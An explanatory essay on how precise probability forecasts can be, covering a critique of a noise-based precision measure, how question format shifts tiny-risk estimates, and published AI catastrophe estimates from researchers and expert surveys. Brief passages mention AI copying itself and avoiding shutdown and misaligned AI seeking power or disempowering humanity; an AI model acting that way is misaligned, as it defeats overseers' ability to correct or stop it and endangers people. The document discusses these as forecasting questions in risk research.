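niplav's 2023 post *precision of sets of forecasts* adds random noise to forecasts' log-odds to find how many of their digits carry information. It describes an invented forecaster, Omar, who gives forecasts such as 24.566%. Within any ten-point range, however, events happen no more often when Omar's forecast is higher. The aim is a measure that would show that most of Omar's digits carry no information.

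The threshold is the width of the noise that lowers the average logarithmic score by 0.01. A threshold of 1.5 means that the random amount ranges from −0.75 to +0.75. In the post, a lower threshold indicates greater precision because less noise is enough to lower the score by 0.01.

The table lists the four thresholds and how far noise of that size can move a forecast. PredictionBook is a website where people record their own predictions.

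| Forecasts | Threshold | 50% can become | 10% can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project surveys | 1.50 | 32–68% | 5–19% |
| PredictionBook | 1.32 | 34–66% | 5–18% |
| Good Judgment Project markets | 1.28 | 35–65% | 6–17% |
| Metaculus | 1.19 | 36–64% | 6–17% |

The post gives these thresholds in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, but its conversions are unreliable. It describes a move from 50% to 75% as one bit, although that move triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 1.58 bits. It also describes a move from 80% to 40% as one bit, when it is about 2.6. In an example alongside the code, 75% becomes 77% after rounding, which is correct only if the program uses natural logarithms. The thresholds are therefore almost certainly in natural-log units, and 1.19 of those units is about 1.7 bits.

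The thresholds also depend on the cut-off of 0.01, which is arbitrary, so they don't mark a natural point where digits stop being useful. The loss from noise grows roughly with the square of its width, so a cut-off of 0.0025 would halve every threshold.

A more basic problem is that noise averaging zero in log-odds lowers any forecast's expected logarithmic score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. For example, moving the log-odds of an 80% forecast up or down by 1 with equal probability gives either 92% or 60%. The average score falls by 0.080 whether or not the event happens.

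Omar would therefore get the same threshold as a forecaster who gave the same numbers but whose every digit was informative. Reversing all the outcomes would not change it. Comparing the results with those of a perfectly calibrated set of forecasts, as niplav suggests, would not help, because a calibrated set with the same numbers would lose the same amount.

The thresholds reflect how extreme the forecasts are, because the same amount of log-odds noise worsens the score more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The threshold for the Good Judgment Project surveys is roughly what it would be if every forecast were 12% or 88%, and the Metaculus threshold is roughly what it would be if every forecast were 21% or 79%. The lower Metaculus threshold is therefore not evidence that its forecasts contained finer information. Rounding has faults too, but it moves each forecast in a definite direction, so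 its effect on the score depends on whether events happen more often when the forecasts are higher.

### Keeping a digit without trusting it

The last digit of a forecast can be worth keeping even when there is too little data to trust it. A forecaster who arrives at 12% after some thought should write 12%, and an analyst who uses that number in a calculation should round only the final result. Lewis recommends that the forecaster also state how much the number might change with more work.

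Readers shouldn't read much into the difference between 12% and 10%. Two forecasters who give those numbers may have no disagreement they could identify, and a forecaster who moves from one to the other may not have learned anything new. An analyst choosing between two plans can check which looks better at 8% and at 16%. If the same plan looks better at both, the exact number doesn't matter to the choice. If the answer changes, the analyst needs better evidence about the event, which a more precisely stated forecast won't provide.

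## Why very small probabilities are a separate problem

The Good Judgment Project's forecasts can't show whether people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues consider is whole percentages, which have no value between 0% and 1%. Decimals would not have helped much, because the lowest bin in the rounding tests covered both 0.1% and 1%. The logarithmic score could not separate answers of 0% from answers of 1% either, because the researchers had changed the 0% answers to 1%.

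The tournament also had too few questions to test such small probabilities. If all 380 had been about events with a 0.1% chance, there would still have been a 68% chance that none happened. If none did, a forecaster who said 0.001% every time would have scored slightly better than one who correctly said 0.1%.

The superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolved quickly. Its organisers were not trying to measure very small probabilities. When the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues accused the programme in 2022 of pretending to assess extreme risks through "sports-like tournaments", Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this "never was the goal". Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, go further and call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with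 the goal of producing useful forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

### Ratios instead of percentage points

Rounding to the nearest 5% turns both 0.1% and 1% into 0%. But for a risk that would kill all 8 billion people, 0.1% means an expected 8 million deaths and 1% means 80 million. The same increase of 0.9 percentage points, from 50% to 50.9%, would raise expected deaths by less than 2%. In log-odds, 0.1% is as far from 1% as 50% is from 91%.

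Whether two groups' forecasts have moved closer together can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity for several months. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said in an interview that he sees little convergence if the ratio is what matters (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

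### What the scores reward

Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 1% can expect a Brier score that is worse by 0.009², or about 0.00008. Saying 60% for an event with a 70% chance worsens the expected score by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Someone who wants to win a tournament therefore has little reason to spend time on whether a small risk is 0.1% or 1%.

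The logarithmic score gives forecasters a somewhat stronger incentive to avoid the same mistake. Its expected penalty is 0.0067, about the same as for saying 56% when the chance is 50%. The Brier score's penalty is only as large as for saying 50.9% when the chance is 50%.

| True chance | Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
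| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00000081 | 0.00067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |

The penalties shrink quickly as the probabilities fall. If the true chance and the forecast both become ten times smaller, the Brier penalty for a tenfold overestimate falls a hundredfold and the logarithmic penalty about tenfold. The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same absolute size, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. Even so, the logarithmic penalty for overstating a one-in-a-million risk a thousandfold is only 0.001.

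Forecasts of quantities such as rainfall, which give a probability for every possible amount, have a more serious problem. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that no proper score can separate the true distribution from one that is wrong about extreme values, and they show that using several scores together does not solve this. They suggest checking separately how often outcomes pass a high threshold and how far past it they go. A forecaster might be right about how often disasters kill more than a million people but badly wrong about how many of those disasters kill a billion. The proof doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, where the Brier and logarithmic scores would both favour the right probability, given enough similar events.

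### Percentages or odds

People's estimates of very small risks can also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. When asked for percentages, respondents gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

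The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. The new form listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Participants estimated each risk by filling in X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median for human extinction was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before.

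The ratio between the two risks barely changed. The AI figure was two fifths of the total when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. People may therefore be better at comparing risks than at estimating each one. However, participants who gave answers near the bottom of the list to both questions would have produced the same pattern.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which had more effect. One attributed the drop in estimates to the format. People usually see percentages in settings such as elections, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in settings such as lotteries, where the chances are tiny. To this reader, "0.1%" feels like a low estimate and "1 in 1,000" a high one, although they are equal. Another reader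 thought the examples had more effect, because several were extremely unlikely events and could have lowered the answers.

Running the two missing combinations would help settle whether the examples or the format caused the drop. A reader proposed giving one group low examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group odds with more familiar examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. Very low answers in only the first group would suggest that the examples caused the drop, while very low answers in only the second would suggest that the format did.

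Karger describes a follow-up which suggests that the examples had at least some effect. When the institute removed the lowest ones, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says these people may be very badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are using the number only to mean "very unlikely", then 1 in 15 million is no more a measured probability than 5% is.

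People can also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, leaned towards optimism that AI would not cause human extinction, then put the chance that it would at about 15%. A form's options can prevent people from entering very low estimates. The blog Slate Star Codex describes an online AI risk calculator whose lowest option was 0.01%, which annoyed people who wanted to enter one in a million.

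Similar results from different surveys don't remove this problem. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 people in the United States, also found a median of 5% for human extinction within 100 years, and its respondents were fairly confident in their answers. But the institute's first survey had produced the same 5%, and that number changed when the question changed.

### Would experts give steadier answers?

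An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the question format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities, so they should notice more easily that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same.

This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be very large. The reader who blamed the format pointed out that if asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the format would affect both groups less than the public, but their published numbers would still be nearly useless. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet run the experiment on either group.

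Experts' answers differ enormously even when the question format is the same. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (titotal) describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and 5 of 157 gave zero for extinction from any cause. Some of this spread must come from real disagreement about the world, so it doesn't show how much a new question format would change any one expert's answer. But a forecaster who says zero has either ruled the event out, which is hard to defend for a question about the next 77 years, or not thought about how small the number should be.

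### Calibration near zero

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated the probability of rare events. One reason is that estimates of very small probabilities have more room to be too high than too low. If the true chance is 0.1%, an estimate can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100. The tournament evidence seems at first to conflict with these studies. Moore and colleagues found that the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were slightly overconfident, especially in their most confident forecasts, which suggests that their lowest forecasts were too low.

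A forecaster can overestimate rare events and still be too low when giving very small probabilities. Suppose that half of a set of events have a 0.1% chance and half have a 5% chance, and that the forecaster gives each event one of these two probabilities but mistakes one in ten of each kind for the other. The events with a true chance of 0.1% then receive an average forecast of 0.59%, which is almost six times too high. But one in ten of the events forecast at 0.1% has a 5% chance, so events with that forecast happen 0.59% of the time, almost six times as often as predicted. The general tendency to overestimate rare events is therefore not a good reason to lower a forecast that is already very small.

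Asking people about an unlikely event may also change how likely they think it is. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once asked about them.

Checking very small probabilities directly against outcomes takes a lot of data. To rule out that events forecast at 0.1% actually happen 1% of the time, a researcher needs about 300 independent events, none of which happens, and that is feasible. Ruling out a true rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such events, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Nobody will ever have that many resolved questions about world politics, let alone about human extinction.

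Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about small probabilities already known from statistics. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the error fell from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4. Here a low-probability example raised the estimate and made it more accurate, so such examples do not always lower people's answers. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger did not know whether examples help on average.

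Pavel Atanasov is leading a larger experiment of this kind with the institute. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up with more data. In 2023, the institute also planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer.

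Success in such tests would be only partial evidence that people can forecast extinction well. Lightning kills people every year, so a forecaster can learn roughly how common these deaths are, but human extinction has no comparable record. Karger suggests approaching harder questions in steps, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time. Past statistics are still relevant to that question, but new technology could make them less reliable.

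### The order of magnitude comes first

If a forecast is 0.12% and the right number is 0.10%, the forecast overstates the expected harm by a fifth. If the right number is 0.01% or 1%, it is wrong by a factor of about ten. When one change to a questionnaire can move the median by a factor of 750,000, forecasters do not yet know the order of magnitude, and the second digit hardly matters. To be precise about such a risk, they must be able to justify choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

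People can sometimes compare very small probabilities accurately. Anyone who knows the rules of a lottery can work out that two tickets have twice the chance of one, however small both chances are. The comparison is difficult when nobody can calculate the risks from known rules or past frequencies.

A reader of Morris's post suggested asking forecasters for the order of magnitude first. They would say whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then choose a number within that range. They would also see what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts extinction from any pandemic at 1% and from a natural pandemic at 0.8% would see that their estimates imply natural pandemics are 80% of the risk, and could then change either number.

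The definition of the event can also change the order of magnitude of a forecast. The 2022 tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than about 5,000 people survived, a loss of 99.99994% of the world's population. Another reader suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. Those outcomes could be far more likely than extinction, so the reader suggested asking about several levels of loss separately.

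When a risk's order of magnitude is uncertain, a decision about how much to spend on prevention should normally use the expected probability rather than a number in the middle. If the two survey medians, 5% and 1 in 15 million, get equal weight, the expected probability is their ordinary average, 2.5%, because the smaller number adds almost nothing. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is only about 0.006%. Even a one-in-ten chance that the 5% figure is right would give an expected probability of 0.5%.

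Morris writes that some supporters of the precautionary principle take this reasoning further. They argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. The reader who proposed asking for the order of magnitude objected that most errors are probably in the other direction, since people rarely think about chances as small as one in 100 million and may say 0.001% when they mean something much smaller. If so, the precautionary rule would raise a number that is already too high. For a risk of this size, knowing which error is more common matters far more than any extra digit, but nobody has yet measured this among experts.

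## What published AI catastrophe numbers can and cannot show

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from one in a million to near certainty. They differ partly because people are estimating different things: human extinction, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or an undefined outcome. Readers need to know which event and deadline an estimate refers to before they can ask how precise it is.

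### The main estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, posted that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The passage quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) includes no conditions, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported the figure as the risk "without proper safeguards". The difference matters because a forecast that assumes no proper safeguards should be higher than one that allows for them.

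Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a vaguer forecast. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or causes a similar disaster. Amodei disliked the term, but gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported this as a 25% chance of a "society-ending disaster".

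Amodei's answer didn't define the event or set a deadline. Its two parts add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling future, so it looks more like a rough split between good and bad outcomes than a forecast of extinction. In 2023, Amodei had put the risk that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). Without a definition, nobody can tell whether Amodei had become more worried since then or was describing a different event.

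Surveys define the event more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group the institute questions repeatedly. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In its 2022 tournament, it asked about deaths on the same scale and, separately, about extinction. Hadshar gives the medians in a post written with the institute.

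Two other studies used different methods. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers.

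| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | within a decade | more than 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none | 25% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
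| Superforecasters, 2022 | same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a lasting collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
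| Concerned group, 2023 | same | 2100 | 20% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or comparable harm | late 2030 | 21.5% |

The group figures are medians, except the Delphi study's, which is a mean. The Delphi figure also assumes that governments and organisations add no new AI safeguards.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

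The Delphi study's 21.5% is one of the highest figures in the table and has one of the nearest deadlines, but its threshold is much lower than the others. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many people as the study's threshold of a million deaths, and a loss of more than $100 billion counts even if nobody dies.

The 2026 panel also answered a question with that financial threshold. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Assuming such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which makes about 16% overall. (The Forecasting Research Institute's wording is unclear, and the one in four may already allow for the event never happening, in which case the figure is 25%.) The same experts put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less, but their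 answer was close to the Delphi study's 21.5% when the event was similar. The comparison is inexact because the 21.5% covers only one of 24 overlapping risks.

A group's mean forecast can also be much higher than its median. If five forecasters say 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 15%. Both are valid summaries, but a reader who compares one group's mean with another group's median may see a disagreement that isn't there.

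The deadline can affect an estimate more than the event does. For the 2022 experts, moving the deadline for a catastrophe from 2030 to 2100 raised the median 34-fold, while changing the event from catastrophe to extinction, with the deadline kept at 2100, lowered it only fourfold. For the superforecasters, the longer deadline raised the median more than 200-fold. A percentage without a date, such as Amodei's, could therefore reflect very different levels of risk, depending on the deadline assumed.

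One person can have several values of "p(doom)", depending on what the term covers. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it for literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a post on LessWrong, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone, and a chance of "maybe about 8%" that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The same beliefs therefore produce a p(doom) of 2.6% or roughly 10%, depending on whether those other ways count.

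### Disagreement about the same event

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament answered identical questions, so differing definitions can't explain the gap between their forecasts. The experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2100, eight times for extinction by 2100, and 200 times for extinction by 2030. The ratio was larger for less likely events, as one would expect if people find very small probabilities especially hard to estimate.

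Hubinger's forecast also conflicts with the 2026 panel's, although they cover different events. If AI kills all humans within a decade, it will also have killed more than a tenth of them by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than 10% must give the second at least that much. The panel's median expert gave the second event 5%, even assuming that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Hubinger is at least twice as pessimistic as that expert, and probably much more so, because extinction is harder to bring about and 2036 is sooner than 2050.

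The widest well-documented gap comes from the adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed, so the final medians of 0.12% and 20% don't show how opinion divides among experts in general. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. Discussion did little to close the gap. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, still about 167 times the sceptics'.

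Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks that depend on thinking, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would commonly develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

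When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do severe harm and what form the harm would take. But a reader who wants the risk of an existential catastrophe this century must still choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of about 100.

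### What surviving would show

The Good Judgment Project could test precision because its forecasters answered hundreds of comparable questions and usually learned the outcomes within months. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is a single question, with no comparable past cases and no outcome for decades. Harford summarizes Tetlock's method as defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, which he calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction. Researchers could score forecasts of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but the scores would come too late to be of much use.

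If the deadline passes safely, that is weak evidence for the lower forecasts. Suppose one person forecasts a 10% chance of catastrophe, another forecasts 25%, and no catastrophe happens. The first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 75%, so survival favours the first forecast by a factor of 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. A reader who assumed that one of the two was right, and had trusted both equally, would now give the first about a 55% chance of being right. Reaching 95% would require surviving 17 independent dangers in total, with the same two people giving the same forecasts for each.

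| Two forecasts | How strongly survival favours the lower | Chance that the lower is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 1.02 | 50.6% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 10% and 25% | 1.20 | 54.5% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 1.25 | 55.5% |
| 10% and 90% | 9.00 | 90.0% |

If people who are nearly certain of doom set a deadline, survival past it could discredit them. Scribner gives the estimate of one such person, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, as 99.99%. Survival would do little to distinguish an estimate of 0.12% from one of 20%, and almost nothing to distinguish 10% from 12%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring 25% over 10% by a factor of 2.5 and 20% over 0.12% by a factor of 167.

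A run of safe years can also be misleading. In a discussion of *Predictable updating about AI risk*, one reader imagines someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of AI doom every year until 2050 and none after that. This person should put the remaining risk at 21% at the end of 2026, 11% after 12 safe years, and 1% at the start of 2050. If doom then arrives in that final year, the forecast will have moved away from the truth the whole time, even though the person reasoned correctly.

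Early years are even less informative if most of the risk comes later in the forecast period. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year. But according to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the current risk low, so 2027 could pass without a catastrophe and leave the forecast for the decade as plausible as before.

The 2022 tournament's longer-range questions could not be scored against outcomes in time, so it used reciprocal scoring, which gave forecasters points for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would answer. Hadshar reports that those who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all experts, though this top fifth had only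 five people.

These results are a weak reason to prefer the lower numbers. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict one another's forecasts. That skill may be related to accuracy over a few months, but nobody knows whether it is related to accuracy over 78 years.

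Rosenberg and colleagues sought earlier feedback by asking participants for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups. Such forecasts can be scored by 2030, but even good ones would leave most of the disagreement in place.

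### The last digit, the order of magnitude and the ratio

A published estimate might carry information in its last digit, in its order of magnitude, or in how it compares with the same person's answer to a related question. The evidence for each of these possibilities is very different.

Nothing supports the last digit of these published estimates. The 2022 superforecasters' median of 2.13% is the average of the middle two of 88 forecasts, so it can have digits that no forecaster chose. The Delphi study's mean of 21.5% comes with a range from 16.9% to 26.4%, which reflects how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

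The last digit of an estimate sometimes comes from multiplication. Hadshar lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 14% chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: 65% that such systems become possible and affordable, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions prove much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 65% that some of the systems then cause the damage. The product is 13.5%. It would be 9% if every probability were five points lower and 19% if every one were five points higher, so the difference between 14% and 13% or 15% means very little.

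The order of magnitude matters far more, but it has only a little support. Forecasters can draw on arguments about how AI might cause a disaster, the absence of any precedent, and what AI systems can already do, but they reach opposite conclusions from this evidence. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Neither group has a record of forecasting anything similar. Superforecasters have been accurate mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar finds little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. The public's answers shifted by a factor of hundreds of thousands when the question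 changed, and nobody has yet tested how much experts' answers would shift.

Giving the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% equal weight produces an average of about 10%, so a reader who doesn't know which group to believe can reasonably forecast 10% rather than a very low number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly describes a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab as possible shorthand for "enormous uncertainty".

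The ratio between one person's answers is probably the most trustworthy of the three. If someone overstates all small probabilities fivefold, both answers will be five times too high, but the ratio between them will still be right. In the 2026 panel, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 was five times as high if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow. For 2030 it was 12.5 times as high, although the institute summarises the whole result as a roughly fivefold increase. A policymaker who doubts both 1% and 5% might still learn that these experts think the risk depends heavily on the speed of AI progress.

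A ratio of two medians can differ from a typical respondent's ratio, because the median answers may come from different people. In another calculation, the institute avoided this problem by calculating AI's share of total catastrophic risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% if AI progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow. These shares still depend on what respondents counted as AI risk. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others counted those dangers as separate.

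Ratios can also help a reader update an old forecast. In a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Someone who now considers such AI very likely by 2070 should therefore read the superforecasters' forecast as closer to 1% than to 0.225%. This assumes that the superforecasters were right about how much the risk depends on such AI arriving, which nobody has tested either.

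People sometimes disagree about the ratios between risks as well as their sizes. In the figures Hadshar lists, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of extinction risk from AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters' AI estimate is only about five times their nuclear one. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between extinction risks and disagree only on their size, which is roughly true of nuclear weapons and natural disasters but not of AI. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters rated nuclear weapons a greater risk than AI, at 4% compared with 2.13%.

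Even people who reject p(doom) figures make comparisons of this kind. Scribner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers any guess wild, but still calls AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This claim about a ratio is more useful than a refusal to answer because other people can say whether they agree. The superforecasters of 2022 would have agreed that AI doom was less likely, but perhaps not that it was a lot less likely.

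For some decisions, only the ranking of the risks matters. At the end of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and of the time of 100 new researchers, even though their extinction estimates differed eightfold. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing efforts to reduce these risks.

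### The dispute over stating a number

Hubinger's post drew criticism from people who accept that AI is dangerous but object to the percentage. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team will assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks, populations to study and well-tested biological mechanisms. There is no comparable evidence for AI extinction, so Gold wants researchers to explain the dangers without "a made-up probability".

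*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, then later admits that the number was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number. People reasonably assume that an expert's number comes from an established procedure, because most probabilities they see do, including rain forecasts, the odds of surviving surgery and election polls.

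Other critics think numbers distort the debate. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) writes that charts, numbers and simulations lend doomsday predictions an "illusory objectivity", as they did for overpopulation forecasts in the 1970s. Recht draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that such calculations give experts too much authority over decisions that also depend on the public's values. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

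Harford doubts that trading estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He gives the example of a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been right, but the company never asked whether people would get that power from its mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Readers likewise can't tell from a single p(doom) whether its author fears engineered diseases, a loss of control or something else, and each would call for different precautions.

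Defenders reply that a probability is simply a clear way to state a belief. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended putting probabilities on events that have no track record, and Lewis argues that a rough numerical guess is better than an ambiguous word. On this view, Hubinger never claimed to have a model. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner.

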